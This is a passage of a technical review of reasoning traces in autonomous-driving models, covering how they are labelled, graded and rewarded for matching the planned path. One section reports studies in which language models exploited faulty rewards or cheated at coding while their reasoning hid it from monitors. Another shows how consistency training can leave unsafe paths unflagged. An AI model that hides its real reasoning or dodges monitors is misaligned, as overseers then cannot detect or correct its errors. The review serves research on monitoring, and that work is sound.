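The process starts with 20-second recordings that contain a clear decision, such as stopping for a traffic light. For most reactions to an event, NVIDIA marks a keyframe about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Human annotators first watch only the two seconds before the keyframe and list what might matter, such as a pedestrian or the state of a light. They then watch the next six seconds, discard unsafe or illegal driving, select the driver's first decision, and write a trace that uses only causes from their list. A different annotator checks each label, and auditors also examine 10% to 20% of the labels.

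Human-verified labels make up roughly a tenth of the data. For the rest, a program finds moments when the car's motion changes, and an AI model such as GPT-5 writes the trace. The model receives the video at two frames per second, the car's path and its meta-actions. NVIDIA prompts it to take causes from the first two seconds and to use the next six to determine the decision.

NVIDIA then had GPT-5 grade 2,000 samples by answering true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Structured traces scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on causal relationships. Some of this gain arose because the questions covered the same items that the structured format requires. GPT-5 may also have written some of the labels it graded, although its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time.

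The rules address vagueness by favouring explanations that can be checked, such as "slow down for the red light", over ones that can't, such as "be careful". They also exclude later events from the list of causes. But the annotator still identifies the decision by watching what happens next, then works backwards from what the driver did to a cause that would justify it. If a car slows near both a speed bump and a waiting pedestrian, the recording may not show which one the driver was responding to.

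A correct explanation of the driver's reasons can still be wrong about the model's. NVIDIA tells annotators to prefer the immediate cause, for example a stopped car ahead over the red light further on. In the crossing example, they would therefore label the braking car as the cause whenever there is one. That label is correct for a planner that copies the car, but it trains a planner that tracks the pedestrian to give the wrong reason. A rule that favoured the pedestrian would instead train the car-copying planner to give the wrong reason.

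The annotators also had information that the model lacks. Their tool displayed lane layouts on a map and boxes around obstacles, while the model receives camera images and the car's past motion. A label may therefore mention a lane connection that isn't visible in the camera images, and training on that label teaches the model to guess. This could be one reason Yu and colleagues found Alpamayo 1.5's traces least reliable for decisions that depend on lanes and gaps.

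Discarding unsafe driving keeps bad examples out of the path training, but it also means that every human-written trace gives a good reason for an acceptable action. A model that plans something dangerous has seen no examples of how to describe such a plan, so it will probably produce the acceptable reason that best fits the scene.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* avoids the spectator problem by recording the steps of the rule-based planners that chose its training paths. With three cameras, training on these traces reduced the average error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres in simulation. Training on much shorter traces reduced it to 0.28 metres, so most of the benefit came from the active constraint and the chosen manoeuvre rather than the full search. The traces accurately describe how the planners chose a path, but they may not describe how the model trained on them chooses its own.

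### A grader that compares explanations

After supervised training, NVIDIA added a second source of pressure on the traces through reinforcement learning. A large reasoning model gives each of the driving model's traces a score from 0 to 5, using the reference trace and the camera images from the last moment before the decision.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Behaviour and causes fully match the reference |
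| 4 | Behaviour is correct and causes mostly match |
| 3 | Behaviour is roughly correct, but causes are incomplete or slightly wrong |
| 2 | Behaviour is partly wrong, or causes are largely inconsistent |
| 1 | Behaviour is wrong or contradicts the reference |
| 0 | Unrelated or opposite |

NVIDIA tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. With the grade as the only reward, the average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5. The same grader produced the reward and measured the gain, so part of the gain may be specific to that grader. Trace-trajectory consistency fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the average path error rose slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. The driving did improve on one measure, as the share of scenes with a close encounter fell from 6.9% to 5.8%. NVIDIA concludes that optimising the text alone can produce fluent explanations that are disconnected from the action. To counter this,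 it added a consistency reward, which the next section covers.

Some of the improvement in the text appears to be real. In one example, the model's trace described a construction site as ordinary traffic before training, but afterwards it mentioned the cones and barriers and the need for the car to nudge right. A grader with the images and a good reference can penalise invented or missing objects, which should make traces better grounded.

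The grader cannot detect whether the objects influenced the path. In the crossing example, both planners output "Slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing", so the grader receives identical inputs and must give identical scores, however capable it is.

The grade can also penalise a true report. Suppose the copying planner makes four attempts at the same scene. Two mention the pedestrian and score 5, and two mention the car ahead and score 3 for an incomplete cause. The average is 4, so GRPO gives the attempts that mention the pedestrian a relative score of +1 and those that mention the car −1. Training then makes the planner less likely to mention the car, even though the car is what it acted on.

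A human grader would face the same limits, and people don't always agree even on what is visible. Foutter and colleagues measured how well four annotators agreed on whether the scene descriptions in 100 driving traces matched the images. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.475, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also compared Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged which traces fitted the scene, and the researchers checked which checkpoint had the smaller path error. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the newer trace was better. But paths also improved where both traces were ungrounded or the older trace fitted the scene better, so a better path does not guarantee a better explanation.

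### What happened when developers optimised language models' reasoning

This kind of pressure can have stronger effects in language models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., March 2025) reports that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can teach it to hide the misbehaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists several later studies with similar results. In one of them, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can become obfuscated when the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the output.

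Yan and Hewitt found that the problem can arise without any reward on the text. They trained three language models with rewards that contradicted the stated task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the models received a reward only for exceeding it. They learned to exceed it every time, and some answers were three times too long. Yet their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Across all tasks, a monitor with access to the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward.

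A driving model could fail in the same way without any intention to deceive. Suppose its path reward puts too little weight on clearance around cyclists. The planner may learn to pass them closely while the model continues to write that it will leave extra room, because its training examples contain such statements.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers should not train reasoning text to "look nice", other things being equal. It accepts that supervising the reasoning may sometimes be worth some loss of monitorability.

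This advice applies only partly to driving. A language model's reasoning can run to thousands of words and often serves as working memory, so grading its style may make it less useful. A driving trace is a sentence or two that the model learned by imitation. It was trained to look like an observer's explanation, so grading it can do less damage. No published study appears to show a driving model learning to conceal its reasons, and the drop in consistency at NVIDIA is better explained by text and path improving separately.

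Short traces, on the other hand, leave little room for secondary causes. In NVIDIA's timing test, 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 of the planner's 99 milliseconds, so developers have a strong incentive to keep traces brief. Evidence from language models suggests that the harm from shortening reasoning varies. When Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to shorten its reasoning in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, its monitorability score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* compares three ways of shortening reasoning and finds that harm is not inevitable.

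### Supervision that could make traces truer

Training can also undo some of the damage. Yan and Hewitt had another AI model examine outputs and their scores and infer what the faulty reward favoured. They then retrained the original models with this description in half of the prompts, so that the models learned to mention the real objective in their reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in a task that involved judging other models' answers.

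Anwar and colleagues rewarded the connection between text and output directly. In the notation used for driving, and leaving out a correction for length, the reward for trace $z_i$ and path $a_i$ is

$$r_i=\log\pi(a_i\mid o,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid o,z_k)$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are different traces for the same scene. Suppose a model writes "nudge left" on one attempt and "wait behind the van" on another. If a leftward path has a probability of 0.4 after the first trace and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.25 and the reward is $\ln(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.47. If the path ignores the text, both probabilities are 0.4 and the reward is zero. This measure can therefore detect a common-cause planner that a text grader would miss.

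They tested it on a coding model that had learned to cheat while hiding it from a monitor. After the new training, the share of cheating the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The rate of cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. This version of the training included a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, to stop the model from inventing a private code. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but had a false alarm rate of 20.1%.

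In driving, this reward would favour text that determines the manoeuvre, but it would not ensure that the stated reason is true. If "nudge left" always led to the same path, adding "because of the parked van" would earn the same reward as adding "because of the cyclist".

A trainer can check the reason a model gives only if they know what influenced the model. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) creates such cases for language models by adding a known influence to the prompt. A model earns 4 points if its answer matches the one the influence favours and its reasoning openly cites the influence. It loses 2 points if only one of these is true and gets 0 if neither is.

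A driving version could erase the braking car from the recorded images and generate the path again. If the planner no longer slowed down, the trainer would reward the original trace for mentioning the car. If the planner still slowed down, and only erasing the pedestrian changed that, the trainer would reward the trace for mentioning the pedestrian. The two planners in the crossing example would then receive different labels, each based on its own behaviour. This would require realistic image edits and several extra runs for each training scene, and it would cover only the influences the trainer thought to test.

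## Training experiments that reward agreement between reasoning and action

Developers can reward a model for agreement between its reasoning trace and its planned trajectory. NVIDIA did this after finding that rewarding the trace alone made the two less consistent. Such training could make traces better evidence about the planner, but it also leaves fewer mismatches for a consistency monitor to detect.

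### Paying for a match

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a rule-based consistency reward, which a program calculates for each output:

1. It converts the planned path into a sequence of meta-actions, such as "gentle decelerate" and "go straight".
2. It parses the trace to find the stated manoeuvre, using the fixed list of decisions from the training labels.
3. It compares the two, once for speed and once for steering.
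4. It pays 1 if both match and 0 otherwise. A trace that it can't parse also earns 0.

NVIDIA adds a reward for agreement between reasoning and action to a grade for the reasoning trace and a score for the path. The path score penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a scene where the lead vehicle is braking. In the first, the trace is "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking", and the planned path is almost straight, with speed falling steadily from 10 to 3.6 metres per second. The program labels this path "gentle decelerate" and "go straight", which fits the trace, so the consistency reward is 1. If the trace gets a grade of 0.8 and the path a penalty of 0.2, the total is 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. The table adds the other three attempts, also with invented grades and penalties.

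| Trace | Path | Trace grade | Consistency | Path penalty | Total | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down" | Brakes | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | +0.95 |
| "Slow down" | Keeps speed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.35 |
| "Keep speed" | Keeps speed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.05 |
| "Keep speed" | Brakes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.65 |

The third attempt keeps driving towards a braking vehicle, but it scores above average because its text matches its path. The fourth brakes correctly but scores lowest. The penalty for keeping speed would have to exceed 1.2 to reverse their order. A collision penalty could be that large, so the outcome depends on how the developer weights the rewards.

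Each total reward applies to the text and the path together, so training can change either one, and the reward is the same whichever changes.

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Consistency | Trace grade (0–5) | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With trace reward | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
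| With trace and consistency rewards | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With trace, consistency and safety rewards | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The 37% improvement that NVIDIA advertises is the rise from 0.62 to 0.85. In one example, the supervised model's trace contained a plan to stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never moved off. After training with the consistency reward, the path completed both steps.

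The consistency reward also brought the model's paths closer to the human driver's, but it did not by itself make the driving safer. Close encounters rose slightly when NVIDIA added it, from 5.8% to 6.2%, and fell to 3.7% only with a separate safety reward.

Some of the rise in consistency may come from changes in wording. If NVIDIA measured consistency with the same program, a model could raise its score by rewording the same decisions in phrases the parser recognises. The rule also gives no reward for a correct but unusual decision that is missing from the list. This may be one way the reward narrows a model's reasoning, which Chembu and colleagues suspect happened to Alpamayo 1.5.

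The reward also applies only to the backbone's tokenised path, but the car follows the action expert's path. Some of the agreement should carry over to that path, but a developer has to measure how much. Yu and colleagues found that 26% of Alpamayo 1.5's reliable traces still didn't match the path.

### Teaching the path to follow text

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) used supervised training instead of a reward. They started from a flaw in ordinary driving data, where a model can usually infer the driver's action from the images and ignore an instruction written afterward to describe it.

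To prevent this, they took moments from drives in the CARLA simulator and calculated several possible futures for each, such as speeding up, changing lane or heading for a traffic cone. Each future came with its own instruction. Because the image was the same for each future, the model could find the right path only by using the text. Some instructions were dangerous, so a switch in the prompt set whether the model should plan the action anyway or refuse, and no car carried out the plans.

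The trained model followed 73.0% of test instructions. A version trained only on CARLA's navigation commands followed about a quarter (the paper gives both 24.5% and 28.2%). That version followed 3% of instructions to change lanes.

This training changes the path to fit the instruction, which is fixed. It is good evidence that developers can train a model to make its path depend on text. However, those instructions came from outside the model, whereas in normal driving SimLingo writes its own commentary before it plans. That commentary usually agrees with the images, so the path could still come from the images rather than from the commentary. Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in driving when the model wrote the commentary first.

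The model in *DriveMA* (2026) outputs a meta-action, such as a right turn, and then a path. A reward for matching the human driver's manoeuvre updates only the meta-action tokens, and a reward for path quality and consistency with the meta-action updates only the path tokens. With the consistency reward, agreement between meta-action and path rose from 88.5% to 98.8%. In one example from before this training, the model stated a right turn but planned a nearly straight path that stopped early.

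Under this scheme, the model gets no reward for changing the meta-action to fit a bad path. Because the two outputs share a network, updates for the path may still alter the text a little. If the stated manoeuvre is wrong, the model still receives the consistency reward for a path that follows it.

### Perfect agreement in roadworks

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded only consistency. Its model drives through roadworks, where cones and barriers replace the usual lane markings. The model writes a reason, then one of five steering labels, then a path of 15 points on the camera image.

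A program calculates the path's average curvature and converts it into one of the same five labels. An exact match earns 1. The right direction with the wrong sharpness, such as "steer left" for a sharp left, earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. The output must also have the right format. The reward doesn't measure whether the path is good, and Jiang and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the supervised model.

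| Measure | Before the reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between label and path | 80.2% | 100.0% |
| ADE, all 15 points | 11.01 pixels | 10.68 pixels |
| ADE, first 5 points | 0.72 pixels | 0.74 pixels |
| Paths that hit an obstacle | 11.49% | 7.03% |

It is surprising that this worked so well, because the reward can change the label as well as the path. A model that always wrote "go straight" and drove straight would have earned the full reward, although only about half of the training paths count as straight under these thresholds. The lower collision rate shows that the model did not simply do this. Supervised training had probably made its labels fairly accurate already, so moving the path towards the label usually improved the path.

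About 143 of the 2,032 test paths still hit an obstacle, and a monitor using the reward's rule would have caught almost none of them. A different check might catch more, because the reward compares only the steering label with the path. The written reason could still contradict either one, and the reward ignores braking.

### Checking the trace by rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, check more of the text. For complex scenes, their model fills in fields for the environment, important objects, available lanes, intended action and reasoning, then outputs a final meta-action rather than a trajectory.

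A program applies nine rules to these fields. If the trace lists an immediate obstacle in the car's path, the decision must be to slow down or stop. If it marks an object or lane as uncertain, the car may not accelerate. If it lists no hazard, signal or blocked lane, the car may not brake without an explanation. Two people reviewed 585 structured traces from the team's annotation tests, and the program's verdict on consistency matched theirs in 96.2% of cases.

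A model that writes "obstacle ahead" and then "keep speed" could satisfy the first rule by braking or by leaving the obstacle out of its text. Yang and colleagues also reward accurate scene fields, so omitting the obstacle lowers the reward. Their rewards change both the text and the decision, while encouraging the text to match the scene.

| Model | Traces that pass the rules | Correct decisions |
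|---|---|---|
| General-purpose Qwen3-VL | 72.2% | 17.8% |
| Supervised training only | 62.2% | 70.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 85.8% | 42.5% |
| Both, with an AI judge | 90.7% | 77.2% |
| Both, with the nine rules | 97.2% | 80.1% |

More consistent models were not always more accurate in these experiments. The untrained model was more consistent than the supervised one but got four in five decisions wrong. Reinforcement learning without supervised training produced a planner whose reasoning and actions usually agreed, but more than half of its decisions were wrong.

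Between supervised training and the final model, the number of traces that broke a rule fell from 162 to 12, out of 428 complex scenes, while the number of wrong decisions fell only from 168 to 114, out of all 574 scenes. Checking traces against the rules can therefore catch at most 12 of the remaining 114 errors. Some of the others occurred in simple scenes, where the model writes no trace to check.

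Violations became more common again in unfamiliar conditions. On six sets of difficult scenes, such as night driving and roadworks, 14.8% of traces broke a rule on average and 34.5% of decisions were wrong. Violations were still a usable signal there after consistency training, but there were far more errors than violations.

### Foutter and colleagues' experiments

Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo checkpoints on 200 scenes and found that reinforcement learning had often improved the path even when the reasoning text stayed the same or got worse. When the two checkpoints gave similar responses, the gains for speed were similar whether or not the text fitted the scene. The older checkpoint did better only where the text had changed and neither version fitted the scene.

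This does not prove that the path didn't depend on the text. Alpamayo's training rewards good paths directly, so paths can improve even if the explanation doesn't change. The result also comes from one annotator's judgements of 200 scenes, split into several groups, so chance could have affected it considerably.

Foutter and colleagues then built a critic called Pinocchio to reward the five kinds of consistency in their behavioural definition of faithfulness. They collected traces from human demonstrations and a supervised planner, and created faulty ones by swapping parts between traces or inserting contradictions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair of neighbouring or related parts as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, a plot of the path and its speeds. On 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the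 check.

Pinocchio is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on these labels. It estimates the probability $c_k$ that each check passes, and the planner's reward is

$$r=-\mathrm{ADE}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\ln c_k$$

plus a term for correct formatting. If every check has a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one falls to 0.1, the sum drops to −2.7. With equal weights and no rescaling, that one failure costs as much as 2.2 metres of extra path error. The total again applies to the whole output, so this reward can move the text, the path or both.

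Foutter and colleagues trained planners on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany. The table compares four planners. The text judge, similar to NVIDIA's grader, is a vision-language model that rewards a trace for matching the reference reasoning. The first column gives the critic's accuracy on 250 held-out examples, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

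| Check | Critic's accuracy | Supervised only | Path reward | Text judge | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 81% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and justification | 78% | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and meta-action | 94% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Meta-action and path | 88% | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 90% | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
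| All five passed | – | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| ADE | – | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

The critic produced the highest overall consistency, but its ADE was about 4% worse than the path reward's. On held-out American scenes, its lead over the text judge was smaller (64.8% to 62.4%).

Most of Pinocchio's advantage comes from the two checks that involve the path. Training with the text judge was better at making the scene description match the image, probably because the judge could compare each trace with a good reference. Pinocchio was also least accurate on the first two checks, so its reward for them was less reliable. An investigator who wants to know what was on the road might prefer the planner trained with the text judge.

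The path reward raised consistency by almost 16 points, although it gave no credit for consistency. The model had learned to describe what a human driver would do, and the reward brought its path closer to what the human driver did. The text and the path could therefore agree more often because both approached the same target, without either affecting the other.

Two other rewards targeted the connection between trace and path more directly. One favoured traces that helped predict the final path, but overall consistency ended at 25.0%, below supervised training. The other swapped in traces from other examples to measure the traces' effect, and consistency reached 43.9%, about the same as with the path reward alone. The second reward might have made the path depend more on the text without improving this score, which measures agreement. Testing that would require editing the finished planner's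 traces.

### The same model family labels and scores

Gemini labelled the data used to train Pinocchio and also judged the finished planners. The planner trained with Pinocchio may therefore have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent, even when those ratings are wrong.

This matters most for the comparison with the text judge, where the gain is only 3.9 points. Gemini would produce that gap if it wrongly passed four more traces in every hundred from one planner than from the other. This could easily happen, since it disagreed with the human majority on 5% to 13% of examples for each check. The 18-point gain over the path reward is harder to explain this way, though its exact size is also uncertain.

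The human comparison does not establish whether the gain is real, because it took place before reinforcement learning, on the dataset used to train the critic. Reinforcement learning favours outputs that the critic scores highly, and these may include errors that were rare in the original sample. Human annotators who don't know which planner produced each output could measure the real gain.

### Hazards painted into real scenes

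In the last experiment, Foutter and colleagues tested the planners on unusual hazards. They took 66 German scenes and had Gemini edit a hazard into each, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a vehicle coming the wrong way. Gemini then judged whether each planner's text and path were appropriate to the hazard, and whether they were consistent with each other.

| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Both, and they fit together |
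|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with text judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained with path reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best planner passed the full test in 5 of the 66 scenes, compared with 3 for each of the others. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but a difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance.

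The low level of joint success is more informative. The best planner responded to the emergency in its text in 12 scenes and in its path in 21. If the two responses were unrelated, both would occur in about 4 scenes, and the planner passed the joint test in 5. That test required more than both responses occurring together, so the result doesn't prove they were independent. Still, it gives little sign that consistency learned on ordinary roads carried over to these emergencies.

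None of the planners had trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the test as a rough indication of robustness. In one scene with a painted cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 generated a trace in which the car would yield, but its planned path steered without slowing down. The critic-trained planner braked, as described in its trace.

### What happens to the mismatch signal

When a trace contains "stop for the pedestrian" but the path continues, training can fix the mismatch either by making the car stop or by changing the text to "keep speed because the road is clear". A reward based only on agreement gives both changes a score of 1, even though the second leaves the danger in place and removes the warning.

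The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 plans, before and after consistency training.

| | Trace and path agree | Trace and path disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 740 → 930 | 200 → 20 |
| Unsafe path | 15 → 35 | 45 → 15 |

Before training, 45 unsafe paths contradicted their traces. Training made 10 of these paths safe. In another 20 cases, it changed the text to agree with the path, which stayed unsafe. The planner became slightly safer overall, as the number of unsafe paths fell from 60 to 50. A consistency monitor's alarms would also be more precise, since 43% of mismatches now involve an unsafe path, up from 18%. But the monitor would catch only 30% of the unsafe paths, down from 75%.

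If training had instead fixed the path in all 30 cases, only 30 unsafe paths would remain, and the monitor would catch half of them. The agreement rate would be 96.5% in both versions, so a developer who reports only that figure doesn't show whether training fixed the errors or hid them from the monitor.

The *WorkDrive* results are closest to the bad outcome, since collisions persisted after the mismatches had gone. They don't show that the text changed to fit bad paths, because some of those paths may have agreed with their labels from the start. Alpamayo 1.5 gives more reason for optimism. In tests by Yu and colleagues, 7 of its 9 unsafe paths with reliable traces still contradicted those traces, even though NVIDIA had already trained the model using reinforcement learning with a consistency reward. Nobody has published the same test on a matched version trained without that reward, so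 it is unknown how many more contradictions there would have been.

### Does the reward make the text matter?

There is a good argument that consistency training can strengthen the text's influence on the path. Suppose a model facing a parked van writes "nudge left" in half of its attempts and "wait behind the van" in the other half. If the model generates the path from the images alone, the path can't reliably match a choice made at random in the text. To get the reward reliably, the model has to either start using the text to generate the path or settle on one answer in the text.

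Alpamayo provides similar evidence. Alpamayo 1.5 responds more strongly to edited traces than R1 does, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning that R1 lacks. If they are right, the reward made the trace influence the model's path instead of only describing it.

But Alpamayo 1.5's newer backbone and larger training set could also explain the result. Even if reinforcement learning was the cause, it combined several rewards, and the traces might have improved enough to become more useful for planning the path without a reward for agreement. To isolate the effect of the consistency reward, a developer would train two copies of the same supervised model, one with that reward and one without, keeping the other rewards and the data the same, and then edit both models' traces in the same way.

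Developers could also keep some checks out of training. For example, they could apply a fixed set of trace edits on held-out scenes and compare the paths generated with and without each edit, using the same starting noise. If agreement rises but reversing the stated manoeuvre still leaves the path unchanged, a common cause probably made the text and path agree more. Random wording changes would serve as a control, since ORION's paths changed even when its text made no sense.

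The edits test influence, not safety, so the developer would also need people to label unsafe paths in unusual scenes. The developer could then report the share of those paths that the monitor misses before and after training. If that share rises while agreement improves, the reward is weakening the monitor. A judge from a different model family, with rules that were not used in the reward, would make it harder for the planner to pass by exploiting one judge's errors.

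Developers also have to avoid using these checks to choose which checkpoint to release. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score has begun to optimise for that score, and will need new scenes to measure the monitor again.

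## Planners that reason in images or hidden vectors

Some driving models no longer write a reasoning trace. They plan from a predicted image of the road or from internal vectors that are never turned into words. Developers say they made this change because generating words takes time, words describe distances and movements poorly, and the text may contradict the planned path. A monitor then has no text to read, but some of these designs produce a prediction that it can check instead.

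### The cost of words

A planner that reasons in text has to finish its trace before generating the path. Dinh and Khan (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, report that planners like Alpamayo spend most of their running time writing the trace and little generating the path. The table gives times for two other models, AutoVLA and OneVL. The AutoVLA figures come from *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026). Lu, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe OneVL in *Xiaomi OneVL*, and Tang and colleagues list its times in their survey.

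| Model | Form of output | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Waypoints written as text | 9.31 s |
| AutoVLA | Action tokens | 3.95 s |
| AutoVLA | Action tokens, after reinforcement learning | 1.31 s |
| OneVL | Written reasoning before the path | 6.58 s |
| OneVL | Hidden vectors before the path | 4.46 s |

The slowest version of AutoVLA spent more than half its time spelling out coordinates, so reasoning is not the only cause of delay. Dropping the written reasoning cut OneVL's time by about a third, and its score on the NAVSIM benchmark rose slightly, from 88.29 to 88.84. Guo and Su report that other planners run 5 to 10 times faster than those that reason in text.

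Developers can also keep the text and generate it faster. Dinh and Khan found that most words in a trace are predictable from the car's past motion, so they used a faster component to draft those words and the original model only for the few that need new visual evidence. This made the reasoning step about four times faster. Because the drafted words are predictable from past motion, they give a monitor little information about the current scene.

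Critics say that reasoning in text is slow and that it can omit or obscure what a planner needs. For example, "Keep a safe distance from the lead vehicle" doesn't specify the distance. Tang and colleagues point out that a trash bin and a stalled car are far apart in meaning, although a planner has to avoid both in the same way.

### Planning from a predicted picture

*FutureSightDrive* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2025) added picture tokens, each standing for a small patch of an image, to the vocabulary of an ordinary vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. The model receives the current camera images and generates one future view from the front camera, with lane lines in red and 3D boxes around other road users. It then generates a three-second path from the current and predicted images.

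They compared this with other kinds of reasoning on nuScenes recordings. A collision here means the planned path overlaps another road user's recorded position.

| Reasoning before the path | Average path error | Average collision rate | Collision rate at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 m | 0.58% | 1.33% |
| Text | 0.97 m | 0.53% | 1.21% |
| Picture and text | 0.98 m | 0.50% | 1.15% |
| Picture with lanes and boxes | 0.96 m | 0.40% | 1.02% |

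The path error barely changed. The collision rate fell by almost a third, but collisions were already rare. On the 6,019 validation samples, the difference in collisions at three seconds between planning with text and planning with pictures is about 12 samples. Pretraining, which included predicting future frames, had already cut the path error from 1.22 to 0.98 metres, so a large part of the benefit came before the model generated any picture while planning.

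The picture seems to influence the path. Zeng and colleagues show a few examples in which they gave the model the correct navigation instruction for the picture but a wrong one for the path. The wrong instruction sent the path well off course when there was no picture, but the path stayed much closer to the correct route when there was one. They do not report how often this happened.

*X-Mind* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPENG, uses a simpler picture. The model predicts 12 top-down sketches that show the road, the other vehicles and the car's route. A panel in one corner shows the traffic light, and a bar in another compares the car's speed with the limit. The sketches fit into 96 tokens. They start as random noise, and five successive blocks of the network's layers refine them in a single pass. The tokens for the path can use the sketches as they form.

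The table gives the error sideways and along the road over six seconds, on XPENG's own recordings.

| What the model predicts before the path | Sideways error | Error along the road | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.240 m | 1.298 m | 1.0 |
| Future camera images (3,584 tokens) | 0.200 m | 1.246 m | 22 |
| Sketch of the present | 0.187 m | 1.213 m | Not reported |
| Future sketches, refined in one step | 0.178 m | 1.194 m | 1.1 |
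| Future sketches, refined in five steps | 0.177 m | 1.185 m | 1.1 |

In *X-Mind*, sketching only the present brings 84% of the sideways improvement and 75% of the improvement along the road. Most of the gain may therefore come from the extra labels for lanes, vehicles, lights and routes used to train the model to sketch, although the paper attributes it mainly to predicting the future.

Refining the sketches in one step left many of them blurred or fading, but the paths were almost as good as with sharp sketches. So a planner can benefit from sketch tokens that a person could hardly read, and a clear sketch does not prove that the planner needed its details.

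### Checking a prediction against the road

A monitor can compare a predicted scene with what happens next. Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the sketch shows the same gap one second later. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 6\times 1^2=3\text{ metres}$$

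The monitor then finds an error of 3 metres. By that time the car has travelled 15 metres, and a radar would have detected the braking earlier. A single error is also normal, since no planner can predict every driver. Repeated errors are more informative. If several sketches in a row show the vehicle ahead keeping its speed when it is actually braking, the planner is probably failing to register that. The monitor also has to correct for the car's own motion, because the car may no longer be following the path that a sketch assumed.

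Developers can calibrate such a check without annotators because the recording of each drive shows the correct answer a second later. They can use these recordings to measure normal prediction errors over thousands of hours. A planner's stated reason for braking is hard to grade because the recordings don't show its real reason.

A monitor with its own lidar detector can check a sketch immediately by looking for the pedestrians it has detected. A missing pedestrian is much better evidence of a fault in a sketch than in a written trace, because a sketch is supposed to contain every nearby road user, while a written trace may mention only the most important cause. This check works only within the area the picture covers. *FutureSightDrive* predicts only the front view, at 128 by 192 pixels, so a distant pedestrian would occupy just a few pixels. The standard quality score for its images compares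 them as a group with real ones, so a good score doesn't show that each car is in the right place.

An image doesn't show which object affected the plan or why. If a car slows near a speed bump and a waiting pedestrian, an accurate image includes both but doesn't show which one the car slowed for. The planner might also predict a cyclist's position perfectly and still plan to pass too close, at 40 centimetres. A monitor could calculate that clearance from the planned path and the image, but it could also use the path and a separate detector.

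The model in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) plans the next half second, generates the view it expects at the end of it, and then analyses which road users in that view pose a risk. It uses the analysis to revise the path and extend it to three seconds. An investigator can check the generated view and read the analysis, but would have to edit the analysis to find out whether it influenced the revised path.

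### Replacing words with vectors

Other planners drop the picture as well. When a model writes text, its last layer produces an internal vector $h_t$ at each step. The model converts this vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary, picks a word $w_t$, and converts that word back into a vector, which becomes the next input:

$$w_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=E(w_t)$$

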